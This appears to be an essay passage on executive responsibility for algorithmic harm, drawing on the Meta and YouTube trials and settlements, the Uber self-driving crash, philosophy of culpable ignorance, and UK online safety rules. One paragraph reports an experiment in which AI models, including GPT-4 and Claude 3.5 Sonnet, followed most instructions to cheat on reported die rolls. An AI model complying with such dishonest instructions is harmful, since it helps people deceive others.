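The best-documented dispute was over filters that imitate the results of plastic surgery. These are not part of a recommendation algorithm, but both the objection and the decision are on record. According to a complaint that a group of states filed against Meta in 2023, Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president in charge of design, proposed banning the filters permanently and had wide support from colleagues. Zuckerberg refused, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. Stewart accepted the decision but wrote that she did not think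 it was right. In court, Zuckerberg called a ban "overbearing" and said the matter was one of expression and choice. Meta shut down all filters made by outside developers in January 2025.

Mosseri, who testified a week before Zuckerberg, said that Instagram makes less money from teenagers than from any other age group because they have little to spend and seldom click on ads. Fortune (2026) reports that Lanier answered with research suggesting that people who join young stay longer. Both points can be true, since a company might lose little this year by protecting teenagers and still want them as customers at 25.

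The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. It found that both companies were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). Ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley on every question, and the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube (Good Morning America, 2026). It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay $2.1 million of the punitive damages (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Meta's total share would be $4.2 million, or about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The case mattered more as a guide to thousands of similar lawsuits than for the money.

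Google said the verdict misunderstood YouTube, which it described as a streaming platform and not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026), and YouTube did the same within days.

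The verdict was against the two companies, and the jury did not have to decide which manager had been careless. Whether anyone could sue the companies' executives personally is a separate legal question.

### New Mexico's judgment

New Mexico's attorney general accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of its platforms and of creating a public nuisance. In March 2026, a jury decided the first claim, finding 75,000 violations of consumer-protection law and imposing the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury and in August ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, most of it for treating young people.

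In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these were harmful to teenagers. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that developers set the goals of Meta's algorithms and could set others, such as education or long-term value to users. In an internal presentation from June 2023, Meta acknowledged that teenagers had worse experiences than adults and that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

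Other documents concerned the accounts that Meta's software recommended. In a test in June 2019, employees classed some adults as "groomers", meaning people who approach children for sexual purposes. Of the accounts Instagram recommended to these adults, 26% belonged to teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote that "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of prohibited connections between adults and minors. Presumably nobody at Meta wanted this result, but a system that learns which accounts a person engages with will produce it unless somebody adds a safeguard.

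The court's findings are about what "Meta" knew. They don't mention Zuckerberg, and the court quotes Mosseri only on how Instagram had become more sophisticated at matching people with their interests. A presentation in a company's files proves that some employees knew about a problem, but it doesn't show which executives had read it.

More direct evidence comes from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who later worked for Instagram as a consultant. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he had emailed Zuckerberg, Mosseri and two other executives in October 2021 with results from a user survey. Among Instagram users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Béjar said that Mosseri met him to discuss the results and that Zuckerberg never replied. Meta has said that such surveys measure users' perceptions, which are different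 from its own counts of rule-breaking posts.

Meta also disputed that it had caused the harm. Its experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media damages mental health. The judge considered their approach too restrictive and preferred the state's expert Zachary Ward, who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students and the medical literature. Ward estimated that 21% of the 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media.

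That is a strong conclusion to draw from a survey taken at one point in time, even after adjusting for other influences, because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. The estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's products or their ranking, so it can't show how many teenagers would have been better off if Zuckerberg had chosen a different goal. Biedscheid accepted that poverty, violence and other companies' apps contributed too, but under New Mexico law Meta needed only to be a substantial contributor.

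The judge ordered many changes, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 and a ban on recommending minors' accounts to adults they are not connected to. He refused to order any change to the design of the algorithms because he considered the state's proposals "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate the constitutional protection of speech and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The ruling therefore left Meta's executives free to continue optimising for engagement, which the court found had contributed to a public nuisance. PBS reported that Meta said it would appeal and that the company had no deadline for introducing the new measures.

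### Tennessee and Oakland

Tennessee's attorney general took Meta to trial in the summer of 2026, claiming that the company had hidden its own findings about teenagers' mental health. The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm opened the defence and testified that protecting children also protects Meta's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*.

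This is plausible over the long run, since parents and advertisers may abandon a platform they consider dangerous. If it were always true, though, Stepanov's proposal would not have needed Zuckerberg's approval. Disputes tend to reach executives when safety and growth conflict, at least for the next few quarters.

Instagram's top data scientist told the same jury that the company wanted teenagers to have more "sessions", or visits to the app, rather than spend more time on it, but admitted that time had been rising too (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). Replacing one measure with another is a decision about goals, but these two measures are hard to separate. A 2020 Meta presentation, which New Mexico used as evidence, contained a diagram with arrows from fewer notifications to fewer sessions and from fewer sessions to less time spent.

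At the end of August, Hall (2026) reported in *Internal Meta documents were at the center* that Tennessee's case, which centred on Meta's internal documents, had ended in a settlement.

Meanwhile, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were trying a joint case in federal court in Oakland. Béjar testified that Meta consistently put profits before safety. Mosseri faced questions about "Take a Break", a feature that prompts users to close Instagram after a set time. When Instagram launched it in December 2021, Mosseri wrote that in early tests more than 90% of the teenagers who turned it on had kept it on. In court, he acknowledged that the percentage of all teenagers using it had been in the low single digits until Instagram made it the default (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

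Both figures can be accurate. If 3 teenagers in 100 turn a feature on and nearly all of them keep it on, the feature does nothing for the other 97. Mosseri had published only the share who kept it on. He told the court that Instagram launched the feature even though most teenagers didn't want it. The decision to launch counts in his favour, but the later decision to turn the feature on by default probably mattered more.

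Zuckerberg was also expected to testify, but Meta settled on 26 August, the day after Mosseri took the stand (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Spread over ten years, the main agreement would cost Meta less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. About $5 billion of the $17.1 billion depends on whether competitors accept similar obligations.

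Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists the terms, which include an option for teenagers to switch to a chronological feed. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Critics quoted by Bansal and Hendrix object that the default algorithm stays in place and that the public will probably never see the audits.

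### Decisions without a name attached

The table sorts the main decisions by kind and gives the evidence for who made them.

| Decision | Kind | Executive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue "meaningful social interactions" (2018) | Goal | Zuckerberg | His own announcement |
| Count a substantial comment as 30 likes | Goal | None named | Leaked documents |
| Increase time spent by 12% in 2016 | Goal | Zuckerberg | His email, shown in court |
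| Reach a billion hours a day | Goal | YouTube's leaders, later including Wojcicki | Their own account |
| Multiply the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 | Goal | Musk | Unnamed employees; Musk denies a boost |
| Recommend accounts without screening out likely groomers | Design | None named | Internal documents and testimony |
| Limit the remedy for long reshare chains (2020) | Deployment | Zuckerberg | A colleague's note of a meeting |
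| Launch "Take a Break" despite low demand | Deployment | Mosseri | His own testimony |

The evidence about executives' decisions is strongest for goals and weakest for design, partly because executives delegate most of the design. Zuckerberg said in 2017 that probably 10,000 versions of Facebook were running at any one time, each testing a change on some of its users. No chief executive could examine 10,000 experiments, and most such experiments concern details, such as the 0.01% gain TikTok measured for X-Rec. Employees choose among the results according to the goal they have been given, so an executive who sets a goal can shape thousands of decisions without seeing them.

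Some of the effects would have been hard to predict. An A/B test lasting a few weeks can show that people comment more, but not that political parties will change their style a year later. Narayanan testified that Meta commonly ran very short experiments. Executives could have asked for longer ones, although even those would have missed changes that affect everyone at once.

The evidence is also selective. Lawyers for the plaintiffs searched years of email for the most damaging passages, and Meta's lawyers chose witnesses who would help the defence. Employees who lose an argument have more reason to leak documents than those who win. If Zuckerberg quietly approved a costly safety measure, that decision would be less likely to reach a jury or a newspaper. An executive may also approve a weight in a conversation that nobody writes down. "None named" in the table therefore means that the public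 evidence does not identify an executive, though one may have approved the decision.

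## When is it fair to hold executives responsible for systems they do not understand?

It is fair to hold an executive responsible for harm that an algorithm causes if the executive had authority over the decision that led to it, could have learned of the danger with reasonable effort, and could have acted in time. None of these conditions requires understanding the code. After an accident, however, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it.

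### How blame moves downwards

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was watching *The Voice* on a phone. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify her as a pedestrian. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

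The driver was clearly at fault. But Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car. It had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked recordings of its drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the driver's distraction was the probable cause and that several failures by Uber contributed, including poor risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers. "Safety starts at the top," the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said, as quoted in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

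Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was later charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) discusses the Uber crash in Tempe as a case where blame fell on the nearest person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

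Operators are not always blamed when a system fails. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the radiation therapy machine Therac-25 caused six known accidents in which patients received massive overdoses. The technicians couldn't tell from the machine that anything had gone wrong. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it.

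Harm from a social media feed usually builds up slowly, and no employee directly controls what each user sees. Blame may therefore be less likely to fall on a moderator than on a loan officer whose name is on a refusal, and more likely to fall on the feed's users. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations of automated decisions can make the people affected seem to have more control than they do. Suppose an app tells a teenager that it showed them a video because they had watched similar ones, and offers a "not interested" button. If the videos do harm, the company can reply that the teenager should have pressed the button.

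### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Blame can also fall on no one. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, using the Therac-25 as one example because everyone from programmers to corporate executives had a part in it. A feed has at least as many contributors. One team gathers the candidate posts, another trains the ranking model, a third proposes the weights, a product manager runs the test, and an executive approves the launch. Each may be able to say truthfully that their own part would have been harmless without the others.

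Whether it is fair to blame someone depends, in Thompson's view, on what that person contributed and whether their excuses, such as ignorance or compulsion, are valid. Thompson rejected always blaming the person at the top, who sometimes had nothing to do with the decision, and blaming only the organisation, which gives individuals little reason to behave differently next time.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different difficulty, which he called the responsibility gap. People are normally responsible only for what they can control and, to some extent, predict. As Lima and colleagues explain, makers and users are less able to control or predict a machine that keeps learning after its release. It could then cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

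Somebody at LinkedIn decided what the model should predict and how much each prediction should count, and those choices affect every recommendation the system makes. The responsibility gap still looks real for a single recommendation, because nobody decides, or could have predicted, that a particular member will see a particular post.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to close the gap. Some would hold the machine itself responsible, but critics reply that punishing something that can't suffer is meaningless. Others regard the machine as a tool and look to the people who designed and used it. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about automated weapons, suggested that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance. An executive who takes a job knowing that it includes answering for an algorithm has less reason to object when asked to do so. This works better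 for accountability than for blame, because promising to answer for harm does not make someone guilty of causing it.

The legal scholar Martin Petrin (2026) calls true gaps "possible but likely rare" in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). Petrin argues that harm from AI can usually be traced to a company's failures in areas such as design, testing, warnings or supervision. The two narrow exceptions Petrin identifies are unforeseeable harms that happen even though everyone took reasonable care, and offences that require an intention or knowledge that nobody involved had.

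### People who set a goal and leave the method open

An executive who gives a team a target usually does not say how to reach it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how delegating in this way affects honesty.

In their first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for each point reported, so honest reports would bring in 35 cents and ten sixes would bring in 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program do it and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

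| How participants gave instructions | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| No program; they reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number rolled | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to use the program, gave almost the same results. The probable explanation is that writing a rule forces a person to spell out the lie ("if I roll a 2, report a 6"), while the dial lets them ask for profit without spelling out how the program should misreport the roll.

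The 15% figure needs care because only one of the seven settings on the dial counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have had a 14% chance of choosing that setting. Köbis and colleagues reached the same main findings when they compared the reported numbers instead, so the scale alone does not explain the effect, but some participants may have chosen a middle setting without much thought.

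The participants also knew that more profit meant false reports, whereas an executive who asks for 12% more time spent on an app, as Mark Zuckerberg once did, may intend no wrongdoing. So the experiment does not show that executives who set goals are dishonest. It does show that people accept wrongdoing more readily when they don't have to describe it, which is a good reason not to treat a vague instruction as an excuse. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding ways of instructing machines that make it easier to claim ignorance of what the machine will do.

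In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for other people or for AI models. People who were told to cheat as much as possible followed only about 25 to 40% of those instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed about 60 to 95%. Newer models may refuse more often. Some editors will object when a newspaper owner demands more sensational stories, but the ranking algorithm behind a feed cannot refuse. It will find whatever raises its objective, so the people who chose that objective bear more of the responsibility for judging whether it is right.

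Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a setting in which people who acted through software cooperated more. Bad delegation happens with human delegates too. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, described in the same paper, people who had to share money through a human delegate tended to pick the delegates who gave away the least.

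### Outrage at algorithms and at people

If the public is more lenient when an algorithm causes harm, executives will face less pressure to prevent it. The evidence for such leniency is mixed.

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first round of screening gave women lower ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist had done the screening, and half read that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 when the screener was human and 61 when it was an algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which seemed to account for the difference. In the last study, people were also less likely to consider the company legally liable when an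 algorithm had discriminated.

However, when Bigman and colleagues asked how outraged people were at the company itself after learning of the discrimination, they found no statistically significant difference between the algorithm (64) and the human (60). People had disliked the use of an algorithm for hiring even before they heard about the discrimination. When participants read that the software came from a firm known for treating women badly, they were as outraged as they were at a human. If this applies more widely, journalists and courts that reveal who made an algorithm, and how, could restore much of the outrage that is lost when an algorithm discriminates instead of a person.

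Other researchers have found the opposite or no difference. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a person for the same act. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But they held the public body less responsible when an outside supplier had developed the algorithm than when it was developed in-house. A manager could therefore reduce the blame by buying the software, although buying it is also a decision.

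Outrage also depends on people noticing that something is wrong. *For Me or Against Me* reports that people react less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves when it comes from AI, because they consider AI fairer. An applicant who trusts the bank's software may never ask why it recommended refusing them. We therefore need grounds other than outrage for deciding whether an executive deserves blame.

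### The argument for executive responsibility

The case for holding executives responsible has five premises:

1. The executive controls what the algorithm is meant to increase.
2. The executive gains when the algorithm succeeds.
3. The executive can obtain the knowledge needed to judge the risks.
4. The executive can change or stop the algorithm.
5. Ignorance is an excuse only if the ignorance was not itself blameworthy.

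If all five hold, an executive who says "I did not know how it worked" has not yet given a good excuse.

It is sometimes easy to show that an executive controlled a system's objective, as when Zuckerberg chose "meaningful social interactions" as Facebook's goal. But setting a goal doesn't give an executive control over every later detail, such as the number of points for each comment. An executive is responsible for what the goal will predictably encourage, and much less for how someone else chose to carry it out. A new chief executive who inherits a harmful objective isn't responsible for its adoption, but becomes responsible for keeping it after having time to review it.

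The second premise, about gain, matters less than it seems to. People who profit from a risk can fairly bear some of the consequences, and the profit gives them a motive not to look too closely. But gaining from a harm does not make someone guilty of it, or every shareholder would be guilty. The argument would still hold against an executive on a fixed salary who was reckless out of vanity.

The useful facts for an executive are what the objective rewards, whom it might hurt, what users complain about, and what the tests did not measure. These are simpler than the path of a post through the ranking model, which the executive doesn't need to follow. An executive can order research on all of them, and employees at Meta had already produced some. Bad news often gets lost on its way up because each layer of managers has reasons to soften it, but executives strongly influence whether people bring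 it to them. After Elon Musk reportedly fired the engineer who brought him unwelcome data, other employees could conclude that bringing him bad news was risky. If an executive asks the right questions and subordinates lie, most of the responsibility moves to the subordinates.

Executives can usually stop an algorithm by having the platform restore the previous version or offer a chronological feed. They might object that doing so would drive users to competitors or cause investors to revolt. Those risks can justify accepting a small harm, but the executive still had a choice and has to defend it on its merits.

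### Culpable ignorance

The fifth premise draws on a debate that the philosopher Holly Smith set out in her 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*. In one of her examples, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds the child. The doctor did not know of the danger, but would have learned of it by reading a recent medical journal. Smith separates the failure to read the journal, which she calls a "benighting act", from the treatment, which was wrong but done in ignorance. Any blame the doctor bears for the blindness comes from the earlier failure.

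Philosophers use the term "tracing" for basing responsibility for a harm on an earlier choice that led to it. Most people judge drunk drivers this way. A driver who was too drunk to see a pedestrian could not have braked in time, but could have decided not to drink before driving. Tracing works only if the earlier choice was itself wrong and the person could have foreseen that it risked this sort of harm. Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that this second condition fails more often than people assume. For example, someone may develop a bad habit at 15 with no idea of the harm it will do at 40.

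Culpable ignorance is easier to judge in executives than in teenagers, because the decisions that left executives ignorant tend to be recent and in writing. An executive might cancel a study of young users, tell researchers to stop putting their findings in emails, or launch a change worldwide without asking what the test left out. An experienced manager would know that each of these choices makes ignorance more likely.

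Gideon Rosen raised a harder objection in papers published in 2003 and 2004. He argued that people are to blame for acting out of ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they did knowing it was wrong. Suppose an executive ignored a safety memo out of a sincere belief that safety researchers always exaggerate. To blame the executive, Rosen would say, we must show that this belief was also culpable, by tracing it back to a moment when the executive knowingly did wrong. Such moments are hard to find, so Rosen concluded that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame.

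William FitzPatrick argued in 2008 that people can be responsible for their ignorance if they had a reasonable opportunity to correct it and failed to do so through laziness, arrogance or self-indulgence, even if they never thought they were doing wrong. This seems right for executives, because finding out about serious risks is part of their job and the company pays for the staff and time to do it. A chief executive who sincerely believes that all safety memos are exaggerated still has a duty to check some of them.

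Ignorance may still reduce an executive's blame. An executive who reads a clear warning and ignores it has usually behaved worse than one who never opened it. Both have less of an excuse once the harm is public. Petrin argues that successful lawsuits put managers on notice of similar harms. He quotes the Harvard law professor John Coates, who asked after the Los Angeles verdict what the boards of Meta and Alphabet, YouTube's parent, would do with the ruling. Courts apply their own standards of what a director should have known, which can be more forgiving than moral standards.

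### Unforeseeable effects and bad luck

Some effects of a ranking change are impossible to foresee. When Facebook adopted its new ranking goal in 2018, its leaders could hardly have predicted that a particular Polish party would make most of its posts negative. It would be unfair to blame them for not predicting this.

People can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing the exact event. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground cannot know which child will pick it up. A feed that rewards comments so heavily might also reward quarrels, and that risk is fairly obvious. Even a problem that was unforeseeable at launch may be well known two years later, so an executive who was blameless for introducing a change could still be to blame for keeping it. If Anna Stepanov's note of the April 2020 meeting is accurate, Zuckerberg had by then heard about the problem and a possible remedy.

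When nobody can predict what a change will do to a billion people, the executive has reason to start with fewer users, keep watching after the launch and make sure the change is reversible. Unpredictability alone does not make the launch reckless, since that standard would condemn nearly every new product. If an unforeseeable harm still occurs, an executive who took all these precautions has to explain it and help repair it, but does not deserve blame. This case is one of Petrin's two genuine gaps.

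The complaint about luck is harder to answer. Suppose two executives at rival apps approve the same untested change. By chance, a teenager on one app copies a dangerous stunt and dies, while nobody on the other app is hurt. The first executive loses their job, and the second gets a bonus. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made such cases famous in the 1970s as "moral luck", and philosophers still disagree about them.

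The fairest response is to judge both executives on what they knew and did when they approved the change. They were equally careless, so the lucky one should also face questions. Judging them this way can't make the consequences equal, because only one company has a family to compensate, and inquiries usually start only after visible harm. But it gives careful executives some protection. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so an executive needs records made at the time that show what they asked and what they were told.

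### Scapegoats at the top

Blaming an executive can be as lazy as blaming the safety driver of a self-driving car. A company under pressure may dismiss one well-known manager and announce a fresh start without changing what its recommendation algorithm optimizes for.

Companies can arrange in advance who will take the blame. In *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), the criminologist John Braithwaite wrote that some drug companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". They had drawn the lines of accountability so that this person would be blamed if something went wrong, and Braithwaite presumed that anyone who served well in the role would later move to a safer one. Blaming an executive is therefore fair only if that person had real authority over the decision, however senior their title, and an inquiry has to look beyond the organisation chart for evidence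 of that authority.

Holding an executive responsible does not reduce anyone else's responsibility, though some people make this objection as if it did. If two people rob a bank together, each is fully responsible. Similarly, holding a head of product responsible for a harmful objective leaves an engineer who hid test results just as responsible as before. The NTSB's findings on the Uber crash are a fair model. They cover the driver, the company and the state's transport department, and also mention that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk. But attention is limited, and a dramatic resignation can end an inquiry before it reaches anyone else.

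### The company or its managers?

The law could make companies pay without having to find a guilty individual. Charlotte Tschider and Petrin both want the law to look beyond the employee closest to the harm, but neither focuses on the personal guilt of executives.

Tschider (2024) writes in *Humans Outside the Loop* that "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems," and gives three reasons why a company might put a person in the loop. Some products cannot work without one, a person may catch malfunctions, and a person can absorb liability that would otherwise fall on the company that created the AI. In American injury cases, a defendant can argue that someone else's error contributed to the harm. In a minority of states, injured people who were even partly at fault recover nothing. This rule is especially harsh when the injured person was also the supervisor, such as a customer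 whose contract requires them to monitor a product they cannot understand.

Tschider would use legislation to shift liability to "humans outside the loop", the people who select the data, design and test the system, and manage it once it is in use. They can make the product safer, while the person in the loop often lacks the knowledge to intervene well. The argument is strong, particularly for decision-support software at banks and insurers, where reviewers seldom have the time or information to catch errors.

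It does not settle who inside the company should be held responsible, however. Many of the humans outside the loop are data scientists and engineers working to deadlines set by others. Shifting liability from the loan officer to the person who trained the model would place it outside the loop, but it would still not reach whoever chose the cut-off or refused to pay for more testing.

Petrin would place liability mainly on the company. Outside strict liability, where fault doesn't matter, the law traditionally makes a company liable by finding a person who did wrong and attributing that wrong to the company. Petrin writes that this is the only way to do it in Canada and the United Kingdom. When an AI system causes harm and no individual was clearly at fault, the victim may get nothing. Petrin prefers to ask whether the company as a whole failed to meet an objective standard of care. Some American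 courts already come close to this by adding together what several employees did or knew. Managers would become "stewards" who make sure that suitable systems and controls exist, and their personal fault would eventually matter only marginally.

Petrin's argument is persuasive when the aim is to compensate victims. A company has far more money than its managers, and an injured teenager shouldn't have to work out which of 50 employees was careless. Requiring personal fault could even hurt victims by giving the company a defence whenever the fault is spread across many employees.

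Liability that stops at the company does less to change decisions than liability that reaches its executives. The shareholders bear the cost, and most of them had no say in the algorithm. Meta's share of the Los Angeles award was tiny next to its revenue. Shareholders who dislike paying such awards can in theory replace the executives, but at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. A company also cannot explain why it rejected a safer design unless the people who rejected it are willing or obliged to say.

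Both kinds of responsibility can apply at once, with the company paying the victims and executives answering for their own choices. Petrin's stewards would have failed if they had left no way for warnings to reach them. Petrin's approach goes wrong in cases with a clear personal decision. If an executive received a specific proposal to reduce a harm and rejected it to protect growth, asking only whether the company had suitable processes would miss the most important fact. Petrin is partly looking ahead to a time when AI makes or shapes most management decisions, but until then people are still making them.

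### Four questions and three failures

Four questions help to decide who should answer for a failure:

- **Authority:** Did the person have a say over the choice that led to the harm?
- **Information:** Did they know of the danger, or would they have known after a reasonable effort?
- **Benefit:** Did they stand to gain from taking the risk?
- **Power to change:** Could they have prevented the harm or stopped it in time?

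Executives can fairly be blamed only if they had authority, information and power. They need not have benefited, but if they did, others can expect more care from them, and a claim of ignorance is less believable. The following three cases are invented.

In the first case, a video app's chief product officer decides that the feed for users under 18 should maximise minutes watched, and the officer's bonus depends on the result. Four months after launch, the company's researchers write in a memo to the officer that teenagers who linger on one dieting video are getting dozens more within a week, and that limiting such videos would reduce viewing time by 1%. The officer never opens the memo, and the feed stays the same for a year.

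The officer had authority over the objective, gained from it and could have approved the limit in an afternoon. They would have known about the dieting videos if they had read a memo from people whose job was to warn them. The officer is responsible for the harm in the months after the memo arrived. Their responsibility for the first four months depends on whether anybody asked, before the launch, what a feed like this might do to vulnerable teenagers. The engineers who tuned the model bear much less responsibility, and the moderators bear none, because they saw one harmless video at a time.

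In the second case, an engineer at the same app leaves out a minus sign. The predicted chance that a user will report a video should lower its score, but now raises it. If the app uses the weight that X listed for reports in August 2026, −234, a video with a 1% chance of being reported gains 2.34 points instead of losing them. On the same list, a like predicted with 100% certainty would add only 0.5 points. Offensive videos fill the feed. After three hours, user complaints set off an alarm, and the team on duty restores the old version.

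The engineer made the mistake, and the colleague who checked the code missed it. Both were probably just lapses. The chief product officer had no say over that line of code, no way of knowing about the error and nothing to gain from it, and the alarm the officer had paid for worked. The officer should explain to the board what happened and ask why testing didn't catch the error, but is not to blame for it.

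The answer changes if the officer had switched off the complaint alarm to meet a launch date, against an engineer's written advice, and the error then lasted three weeks. The missing minus sign is still the engineer's mistake, but most of the delay in fixing it can be traced to the officer, who could understand the warning without understanding the code.

In the last case, a bank's software recommends refusing a mortgage but displays a warning that the applicant's income is missing, the score is unreliable and the loan officer should phone the applicant. The officer is properly trained and has 20 minutes for the file. The bank sets no quota for agreeing with the software, and this officer has overruled it before without trouble. Late on a Friday, the officer reads the warning, confirms the refusal without calling and goes home. The applicant's family loses the house they were about to buy.

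The loan officer is responsible for this refusal. The officer had authority over the decision, had the information on the screen, and could have put things right with one phone call. The officer also received the benefit, though it was small. The bank's executives chose the software, but they anticipated this weakness and gave the officer everything needed to deal with it. The officer therefore had far too much control to count as a moral crumple zone. If the bank's records showed that most of its loan officers ignored the same warning, the executives would also have a failure to explain, but this officer would still be responsible for the refusal.

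## What do online safety laws require of senior managers?

Online safety laws in the United Kingdom and the European Union require senior managers to manage risk, but they do not make an executive personally liable for choosing a harmful objective. In the UK, managers mainly risk prosecution when their company misleads or disobeys the regulator. The EU's main law allows fines only against the company.

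Lawmakers can hold senior managers accountable in four ways. They can make a company name an accountable person, give duties to its management body (the board or its equivalent), punish managers who obstruct the regulator, or punish managers whose company disobeys an order. The UK uses all four to some extent, while the EU relies on duties for the management body.

### Someone to answer to the board

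The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires platforms to reduce the risks from illegal content and content harmful to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and publishes codes of practice that recommend ways to reduce these risks. It issued its code on illegal content for social networks and similar services in February 2025. Its later changes on intimate images, set out in *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), did not change the governance measures.

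Those measures appear in Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025), the version that went to Parliament. Every service, however small, should name a person accountable to its "most senior governance body" for its duties on illegal content and complaints (measure ICU A2). This person must explain and justify the company's actions and decisions to that body, including how it handles any risks that remain after it has followed the code.

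Larger or riskier services should also have written statements of responsibilities for the senior managers who make decisions about illegal harm (A3). Each statement shows what the manager is responsible for and how that fits into how the company is run. The finance industry has similar documents. The statements could help with the problem of many hands, because an investigator would no longer have to work out from old emails who was in charge of what.

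Under the code, services that are both large and exposed to several kinds of illegal harm should have an internal team that independently checks whether their safety measures keep working (A4). The team reports to the board or an audit committee, and it can be an existing internal audit department. The boards of large services should also review the risks of illegal harm every year, and companies should report unusual increases in illegal content to the board. A fixed route to the board may be one of the code's more useful ideas, because it gives managers less chance to soften bad news.

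The measures are recommendations. A company that follows them counts as complying with the related duties, and a company that uses another method must record how it meets those duties. In *Volume 1 governance and risks management*, Ofcom said it took the measures from industries with a longer history of managing risk because it was not satisfied that governance in the technology sector was "universally good enough".

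About two-thirds of the risk assessments Ofcom reviewed did not name a specific person responsible for producing or overseeing them, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*. Some of these companies may have named someone accountable elsewhere, but this is a poor start for a system that depends on knowing who is responsible.

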